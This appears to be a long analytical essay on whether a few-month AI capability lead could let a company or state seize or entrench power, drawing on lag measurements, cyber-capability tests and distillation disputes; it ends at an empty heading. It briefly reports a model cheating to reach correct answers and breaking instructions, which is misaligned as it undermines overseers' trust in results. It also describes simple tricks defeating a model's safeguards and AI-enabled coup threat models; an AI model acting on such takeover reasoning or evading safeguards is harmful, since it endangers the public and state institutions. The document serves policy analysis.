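# Whether an AI Lead of a Few Months Is Enough to Seize or Entrench Power

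## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Only a handful of companies build such models, and competitors can usually match the best model's capabilities within months. Some people who study AI and political power find this reassuring, because a lead of a few months seems too short to take over a country, let alone keep control of it. Others reply that a coup or a cyberattack can take less time, and that a few months may become a large advantage once AI systems speed up AI research.

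The dispute is about how long a lead lasts and how much time its holder needs to use it to change who holds power.

### The two positions

David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, offered reassurance in an August 2025 post, reprinted in full in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He wrote that the leading models were clustering around similar test scores and kept overtaking one another, which should not happen if one of them were improving itself out of reach. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan's conclusion that the political result would be "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" rather than a single dominant machine. Axios, in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), took his message to be that competing models were "diffusing power". Sacks added that the race was dynamic and the situation could change.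 By May 2026 he was comparing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to Standard Oil, according to a podcast summary by Shortform (2026).

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue more carefully against the belief that the first country to build very advanced AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. They suggest that if levels of AI capability were numbered, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 even if no country could dominate a rival just one level below it. The leader would then need a big lead, which is hard to get because followers can copy the leader's model, steal it or sabotage the data centres it depends on. The paper doesn't describe any of this as conclusive.

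In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, the blogger Alderson writes that if freely downloadable models stopped keeping up, economic theory would point to a historic concentration of power and wealth in a few companies. Alderson allows that this fear may be unwarranted.

Sacks and the two philosophers claim that close competition makes domination less likely. Together, the sources suggest a stronger thesis, that concentrated AI capability becomes politically dangerous only once its spread slows down. This thesis is a reconstruction, since none of these writers says "only", and it is much harder to defend.

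Others argue outright that a lead of a few months could be enough. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the Situational Awareness chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, considers it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid "intelligence explosion", where AI improves AI. Those months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had already argued that 0.3 to 3 years might be enough if progress ran 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. He was answering the objection that other projects would always be close behind and would band together against the leader. The research organisation Forethought applies the point to domestic politics in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), arguing that once progress accelerates, "a delay of months could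 represent an enormous capabilities gap" between the few with the newest systems and everyone else.

Forethought's researchers largely agree with Sacks about what a balance of power does. They write that if everyone had the strongest capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. But they doubt that other actors will have those capabilities in time. The two sides therefore disagree about when a balance will arrive and whether a late one can undo what happened before it.

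This claim is often confused with another, that the leader will stay ahead permanently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects several versions of that second claim, including the idea that past some point a leader could hold or widen its advantage indefinitely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls it the "durable lead assumption" and disputes it, noting that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure but has not turned this into a durable gap in capability. Such evidence counts against a permanent lead, but it leaves open whether someone could use a short lead to seize or entrench power, or turn it into an economic position that then grows by itself. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma models this last possibility for the research organisation RAND.

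### Lead, lag and diffusion

A *capability lead* is the time between one actor being able to do something with AI and a given rival being able to do it. Its length depends on the rival, since the same company may be two months ahead of one competitor and two years ahead of a government ministry. *Catch-up lag* is the same interval from the follower's side. Researchers usually measure it in months between models of equal performance.

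*Diffusion* means the spread of a capability from its first holder to others, by any route. One route is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Another is the release of an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. Running the model still takes chips, and building a better one takes many more. The US telecommunications agency NTIA judged that open weights would probably do little to change the industry at the frontier, because developers there need so much computing power and other resources.

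Some writers use "diffusion" for a slower process, the adoption of AI by offices, factories and agencies that must first change how they work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months but that adoption across the economy is slow. These claims are compatible because a rival laboratory can have an equally good model long before a power company puts one to use.

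A lag in months can also mislead about the distance it stands for. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the capability gap (how much better the leader's systems are), the calendar lag (how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now) and the catch-up time (how long the leader could halt and still be ahead). In Gan's model a follower advances at speed *a* through its own research, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

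ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months,

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Gan's main scenario, which also lets research speed up over time, has a follower six months behind that needs twelve months to catch a leader standing still. The follower had been keeping pace largely by learning from the leader, and as the gap closes there is less left to learn. The inputs come from a scenario and are not measurements. Still, the mechanism gives a reason to be wary of reading a six-month lag as six months of safety: in the model, anything that cuts diffusion, such as better secrecy, lengthens the time a follower needs.

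### Four leads that people confuse

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them, and restricted access to it. *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, which it also planned to give only to a small set of companies. On that evidence, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was short, but the public would not have gained access to either model when OpenAI caught up.

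This last gap is the lead of *insiders over the public and the state*. It depends on who may use a model, and it can be long even when companies compete fiercely. Forethought points out that developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and expects executives or senior officials to gain access that even their own employees lack. The state may be among the outsiders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* says that the leading laboratories understand their systems better than regulators do, and that with superintelligence they could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, said of Mythos that a private company now held powerful zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack through software flaws unknown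 to those who could fix them. The computer scientist Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that gated access is itself a problem of power, whatever its holders do with it.

Aschenbrenner worries about the lead of *one country over another*, chiefly the United States over China. That lead bears on war and coercion between states but has little to do with a coup at home, because a Chinese laboratory that caught up would not help an American court resist one.

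Another relevant lead is that of *closed models over open-weight ones*, which determines when almost anyone can have a capability, including people whom no company would accept as a customer. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Toner, distinguishes the frontier, which keeps moving and stays expensive, from any fixed level of capability, which gets cheap fast. A fixed capability often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. If a plan needs only a fixed ability, such as breaking into a particular kind of network, it stops being viable when defenders reach the level they need to stop it, even if the leader has advanced further by then. A plan that depends on being smarter than the opposition remains viable for as long as the leader is far enough ahead.

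### Comparing the time needed with the time available

To *seize* power here means to take control of a state or another powerful institution from those who hold it. An *AI-enabled coup* is an illegitimate seizure of a state by a small group that relies on advanced AI. To *entrench* power is to make it hard to remove, so that it lasts after rivals have caught up. A sitting government can entrench itself without seizing anything. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that a successful seizure may still fall well short of general domination, since no single institution today makes all the important decisions.

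*Exploitation time* is the time a leader needs to prepare and carry out a use of its lead that changes who holds power. Write *P* for the preparation, *A* for the action itself, and *L* for the capability lead over whoever could stop it. The plan fits inside the lead if

*P* + *A* < *L*.

If several actors could each stop the plan, *L* is the shortest lead over any of them. *P* covers only work that needs the AI capability, since other work, such as recruiting allies or buying chips, can start earlier. A plan that passes the test can still fail. Some opponents can stop a plan without the AI capability. For example, if the army stays loyal and can arrest the plotters, they have no window in which to act.

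Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company releases a model and a competitor releases an equal one five months later. The public record shows a lag of five months, but the first company had been using its model in-house for two months before release, so its staff had the model seven months before the competitor's launch. That is enough time for a plan that takes six months to prepare and a week to carry out, with about three weeks to spare, but not for one that takes twelve months to prepare.

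The seven-month lead is only over people who have to wait for the competitor's launch. If the competitor also used its model in-house for two months before launch, its staff were five months behind, and the six-month plan would finish too late, a month after they caught up. Public release dates don't show which figure is right.

There is also a correction in the attacker's favour. A follower who has a capability may not yet have deployed it in defence. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, treat adaptation as separate from diffusion: it means reducing the harm expected from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. With *D* for the time that defenders need after they obtain the capability, the condition becomes

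*P* + *A* < *L* + *D*.

If defenders in the invented example need four more months to repair their systems, the window grows from seven months to eleven, which is still too short for the twelve-month plan.

*D* could easily be the largest term. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that an attacker can skip slow organisational adoption, whereas schools, hospitals and power grids need money and planning to become safer. In a passage that *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* quotes, Anthropic said that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years", while it expected frontier capabilities to advance substantially within months. Toner calls the interval before a dangerous capability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer", and insists that it helps only if people use it to build defences. She has in mind terrorists and criminals, who get the capability after the leader does, so the delay gives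 defenders time to prepare. When the would-be attacker is the leader, slow repairs leave defenders exposed unless the leader shares its tools early.

Gan's paper makes this comparison from the defender's side. Two countries agree to pause AI development, but the weaker one secretly continues. The time the stronger country takes to detect this and restart must be shorter than the time the weaker one needs to catch up. In Gan's calibration, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause but 8.61 months a year later, because computing power keeps growing. A ten-month detection time would therefore be short enough at first but too long after a year. Even then, the overtaken country would still reach the model's final milestone first if it restarted on schedule. In that scenario, a temporary lead matters only if, as Gan suggests, the leader can use it before the other country reaches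 that milestone.

Entrenchment adds a further condition: the result has to survive parity, the point at which rivals have the same capability. Adding up the months of a lead can't show whether it will. A legally established office or a long contract may last beyond parity, while access to a rival's computers may end once the rival repairs them. In Hadshar's story, a fictional company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and its competitors follow within months. When the US government puts the country's AI development under a council, Apex uses its early lead to obtain three of the nine seats and the contract for the council's security systems and AI advisers. The seats do not lapse when a competitor's model catches up, though in the story the council's control over AI development also makes it harder for domestic competitors to catch up.

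## How far behind the followers are

Nobody can directly observe *L*, the lead that a plan has to fit inside, so researchers estimate it from test scores. They find the first leading model that scored at least as high as a follower's model. The lag is the time between the two releases.

A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights became public on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that it scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models, and the lag had grown to 93 days. A follower's lag is always shortest on release day, then grows by a day every day until a better follower appears.

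Followers' lags at release have varied a lot, with no clear trend. Raschka puts the lag at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026.

### Averages over time

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that open-weight models had trailed the best models by three months on average since January 2023. Its May 2026 update put the average since January at four months, or 8 points on its general capability index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in a period, so a new release doesn't distort the result.

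The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts a follower as level with an older model if the follower scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by score Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But its plausible range was 148 to 159, so it could count as level with a newer model under the lenient definition. When Epoch required the follower's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

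According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 index points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that speed, an 8-point gap takes about seven months to cross, and Epoch's confidence range for the gap, 7 to 11 points, corresponds to six to nine months. By this rough check, six months looks more believable than four for the spring of 2026.

The measured lag also depends on the index used. The June 2026 forum post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew a popular chart of the lag using Epoch's index instead of Artificial Analysis's. The original chart showed the lag collapsing at the end, and the new one differed noticeably. The choice of index alone may explain some of the difference between Raschka's two or three months and Epoch's four to six. The lag also varies with the skill tested. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it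 at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

### The lag in cyber skills

The most detailed study of a single dangerous skill is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways.

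One test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A technically minded novice could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best models from four months before it, and V4-Pro matched a model from five months before it.

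The other test used simulated networks, mainly one called The Last Ones, which represents a company with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence than the tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or just loses track of what it is doing during a long attack.

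Together the tests showed a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The followers were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full-length run on a network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An outsider who gets a capability later may therefore pay much less to use it than the leader did, although V4-Pro was also the weakest of the four models on the network.

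Other estimates are similar. According to the newsletter *Import AI 452*, a study that rated models by how long their hacking tasks take human experts put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's cyber index. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their results don't show that the gap widened over the summer.

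### Whether the newest jump spreads as fast

All these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the level followers have now reached, but someone planning to use a lead needs to know how long followers will take to match the leader's present level. The two numbers agree if progress is steady, but they can differ after a sudden jump.

AI cyber capabilities jumped in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on the cyber index. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest advances it has seen, and it warned that its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances.

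Kimi K3 was the first follower to be compared this way. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that it was far behind the leading models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable models had completed it in six and seven.

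The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20. With partial credit, Kimi K3 scored 32% overall and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified success on the hardest set.

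The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. That is the right comparison here, because a company's own insiders might not face those safeguards either.

Raschka puts the same model, Kimi K3, only 95 days behind on general ability. A rival can be three months behind on average and still be unable to do the one thing that a particular plan, or a defence against it, requires. A success rate of one in ten can also understate what a rival could do. If that were the true rate, an attacker who could make ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Starting over is easy in the simulated network because it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

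The next follower came much closer. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". This was five months after Mythos Preview was announced. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

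Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had warned that this would happen, so its judgement needs outside support, and Epoch provides some. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports more mixed results from Irregular, which saw the model succeed at multistage attacks but break its instructions in separate tests.

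Barry's figure of six to seven months doesn't establish whether GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview. Counting back from GLM-5.3's August announcement gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. Counting back from the October publication gives March or April, around Mythos Preview's launch. Followers had the same kind of ability after about five months, though perhaps not the same level of it. That is close to the lag AISI had measured before the jump, so the jump gave Anthropic little extra time over open-weight developers, at least in this one case.

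### Between countries and between companies

Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, so Raschka's 93 days is also the latest measured lag between the American frontier and China's best open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If China has a stronger closed model, the national gap is shorter than 93 days. CAISI had found a longer gap in the summer. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability, and with Opus 4.6, a model four months older, in cyber ability.

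The gap may grow again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. Raschka's figure, by contrast, describes the lag as it stood a week later.

News reports often give the national gap as a percentage rather than a length of time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models scored 6% lower in June, after averaging 10% to 15% lower over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. These percentages are a poor guide to how far behind the models are in time, because they depend on where an index sets its zero. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 8% below the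 leading model and three months behind. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 was only 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro in April, but its lag was longer.

American companies are closer to one another, at least in what they release. The same look-back on Epoch's scores from the spring of 2026 gives these lags:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro overtook Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro after 14 days.
- Anthropic's Opus 4.7 came out 56 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored slightly higher.
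- Meta's Muse Spark came out 62 days after Opus 4.6, which had also scored slightly higher.

The scores differ by less than their margins of error, so the exact gap in days is uncertain, but the companies were clearly within a couple of months of each other.

Their restricted models are harder to compare. In April 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in building a model with comparable offensive cyber abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that month. In CAISI's later tests, GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits but slightly ahead on a set of security puzzles. In software engineering, it was about level on one test and clearly behind on another. Six months may have been right for exploits, but it probably overstated the overall gap between the two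 companies.

The leader may have only weeks to carry out a plan that a competing company could stop, but it may have several months if only the public or a foreign state could stop it.

### Tests that flatter the follower

Developers can tune a model to do well on a public benchmark without making it equally good at other work. Epoch AI reports some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, which would make the measured lag too short. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are a good illustration because they include PortBench, CAISI's own private test of rewriting a program in another programming language.

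| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing real software bugs (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. On PortBench, CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

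Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though, because ExploitBench is public and GLM-5.2 is far behind there as well. Every strong model now scores above 90% on the maths and science tests, so they can't show a gap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. It also says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, even though R1 was only 130 days behind by Raschka's measure, but argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

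One error makes followers look further behind than they are. AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open-weight models it tested, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. A determined user could adapt such a model to one task for better results. I still expect the errors on the whole to make followers look closer than they are, because the private test and the hardest public test both show large gaps.

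### What leaders keep in-house

Release dates leave out how long each developer held its model before releasing it, so the correction is

true lead = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

The holding times of a few models are partly known. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview in April 2026 and, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, about two months later. The Chinese delays on record are shorter. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, and Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 was two weeks.

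These are all minimums, because they start at the announcement and a company's staff can use a model before then. Forethought's claim that developers use models internally for months before release fits the two American cases, but two cases are too few to show what is typical. A company can also choose to hold a model longer because it fears misuse or wants to keep an advantage.

The correction can be large. Raschka dates the level that Amazon's Ergo has reached to the release of Fable 5 on 9 June, which gives a lag of 177 days. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic and its partners had a model at that level in April, and the lag was closer to eight months than six.

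## How followers catch up, and why that is thought to make short leads harmless

A follower can catch up by training its model on the leader's outputs, copying published research, hiring the leader's staff, stealing the model, working out the method independently, or downloading weights that another developer has released. The belief that short leads are harmless depends on followers being able to keep using these methods, and a leader can restrict most of them.

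### Training on the leader's outputs

Distillation works best when the stronger model's answers include its reasoning, the working it writes out before replying. In one experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), the small open-weight model Llama-3.2-3B solved 3% of a set of primary-school maths problems after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on worked solutions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. The worked solutions helped much less on competition problems, raising its score from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

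Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so developers there use proxy services that resell access from thousands of fake accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude this way. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax was still collecting when a new Claude model came out, and it moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported larger numbers in September.

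| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given |
| Z.ai | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
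| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Some of this traffic came from the developers' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. OpenAI also told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to harvest outputs from American models automatically, according to Just Security.

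The US government backed the companies' accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six developers and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. China dismissed the claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The counts come from the company making the accusation. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report, treats Anthropic's earlier figures as allegations without independent verification. The report adds that converging test scores can't show how much of the catching up came from distillation rather than Chinese engineering.

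Collecting the data is the quick part. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a dataset for this kind of training usually has around a million prompts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, so even if each task takes many exchanges, a large developer could gather enough within weeks. The follower then has to filter the data and put its model through extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. Lambert thinks distillation matters less as this stage grows. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, also denies that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress.

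The American agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert says the timing makes any effect unlikely. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt by Z.ai. The agencies also get dates wrong elsewhere. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic released it in late September 2025. Moonshot may have done some late training on Fable data, but Lambert's account fits the dates better.

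Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation lets a follower reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Distillation works best for narrow skills. A White House memo quoted by Defense One (2026) acknowledges that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

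The leader can ban suspicious accounts and show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. A student model can still learn something from summaries, according to *The Distillation Game*, so showing only summaries slows the follower without stopping it. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Lawsuits are less promising. A Chinese compliance specialist quoted in Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) said the companies had turned to lobbying because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. The industry is also divided over tighter rules. In July, Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter defending distillation as an essential technique and opposing sweeping restrictions.

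The surest defence against distillation is to keep the model off the market. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models. But a company can't protect its competitors' models. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable and gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, both of which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

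### Papers, people and rediscovery

Published research gives followers a method, but they must still use it to build a model. They can do this even with incomplete information. After Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built its own version within seven months, before DeepMind had published the full details. Epoch AI estimates that the team's version was about 80% accurate on a standard measure, compared with 90% for the original.

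A follower can also rediscover a method alone, and it helps to know that somebody else has succeeded. A leader reveals that much by selling a product, even if it keeps the method secret. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, prompted several competitors to build their own within months. Epoch relays a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that never appears in papers. Leaders keep their researchers mainly by paying them more. Epoch estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Leaders also benefit from these exchanges, because staff move to them too and they read the followers' papers.

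A follower that knows the whole recipe for a model still needs the chips and time to train it, and Epoch assumes training takes about three months. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still had to do most of the research even though they could borrow ideas.

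Followers can catch up faster when the advance doesn't require a new model. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, says in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* that much progress now comes from further training of existing models. Followers can copy such improvements without training a new model from scratch. This fits data from Cloutier and colleagues, in which open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1 but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the period of reliable AI agents.

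### Stolen and released weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished model, even if the leader has never released it. Running it takes chips, and the weights don't include the data and training methods needed to build its successor. Someone who steals the methods instead must still pay for a training run. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a frontier training run costs nearly $1 billion and needs hardware that export controls keep from America's adversaries, so stealing a model could be far more attractive than building one. The defence against theft is tight security, including strict limits on who can access the weights.

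When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can legally download the same files immediately. After Z.ai released GLM-5 in early 2026, others quickly produced a compressed version that could run on local machines without internet access. People who download a model don't necessarily get its training data, and they still need expensive hardware to run the largest models.

A leader can withhold the weights of its own models, but it can't stop other companies from releasing theirs. Whether followers keep doing so is a business and political decision, and companies change their minds. Epoch notes that Alibaba keeps its best models closed while releasing others, and that Meta seemed to be retreating from open weights in the spring. In August, according to Caixin, Meta released the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer.

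### The reassuring argument

The case for treating short leads as harmless needs three premises:

1. AI gives someone power over opponents only to the extent that it is better than the AI they have.
2. That advantage disappears within months, because followers catch up.
3. Turning the advantage into control of a state or another powerful institution takes longer than that.

If all three premises are true, *P* + *A* is longer than *L*, and anyone planning a takeover will face equally equipped opponents before the plan is complete. The routes above are good evidence for the second premise in the case of released models. There is much less evidence for the third, because no one is known to have tried to take over a country with a frontier model.

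The first premise is weaker than it looks, because an army commander with the same model as a shopkeeper still has more power, having troops to use alongside it. Defenders may also not be ready when they get access, and their delay *D* can leave the attacker time to act after the lead has gone.

Those who expect AI to speed up AI research dispute the second premise, because followers might stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. The economic version of this objection is that an early lead could bring in money and computing power that widen it, so the advantage never shrinks.

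The possibility of a fast coup or cyberattack counts against the third premise. If insiders can prepare in secret with a model that nobody else has, the public part of the operation may take only days. The premise is more plausible for relations between states, because an AI lead doesn't quickly neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons.

An optimist who gives up the third premise can still rely on the first. If power depends on having better AI, a leader who seizes power should lose it when rivals catch up. But a ruler who has replaced the judges and police chiefs no longer needs better AI than everyone else to stay in power, so entrenchment matters even if every lead is short.

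### The fast follower

Parker Whitfill, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the second premise against the claim that self-improving AI would secure a permanent lead. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT 6, which trains GPT 7, which trains GPT 8. A follower who can use GPT 8 can have it train GPT 9 without paying to develop GPT 7 or GPT 8. Whitfill concludes that this follower would be ahead of OpenAI after spending far less.

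The follower's saving is real, but it doesn't by itself put the follower ahead. OpenAI would also have GPT 8, and would have had it first, so the follower overtakes only if it makes better use of the model. That is difficult with fewer chips. Automated researchers run on chips and need more of them for experiments, so a company with a tenth of the computing power can run roughly a tenth as many researchers. Still, Whitfill's example shows that catching up may take few resources even when each advance takes many, so a company can't count on a permanent lead.

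The argument also assumes that the follower can get GPT 8. People replying to Whitfill's post dispute this. OpenAI could keep its best model for internal use and sell weaker or more specialised ones, or products that the model had built. It could also limit how much outsiders use the model, which would matter if automated research needs a lot of computing. The follower would then have only GPT 7, or too little access to GPT 8 to do much research.

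### What it costs to keep a model back

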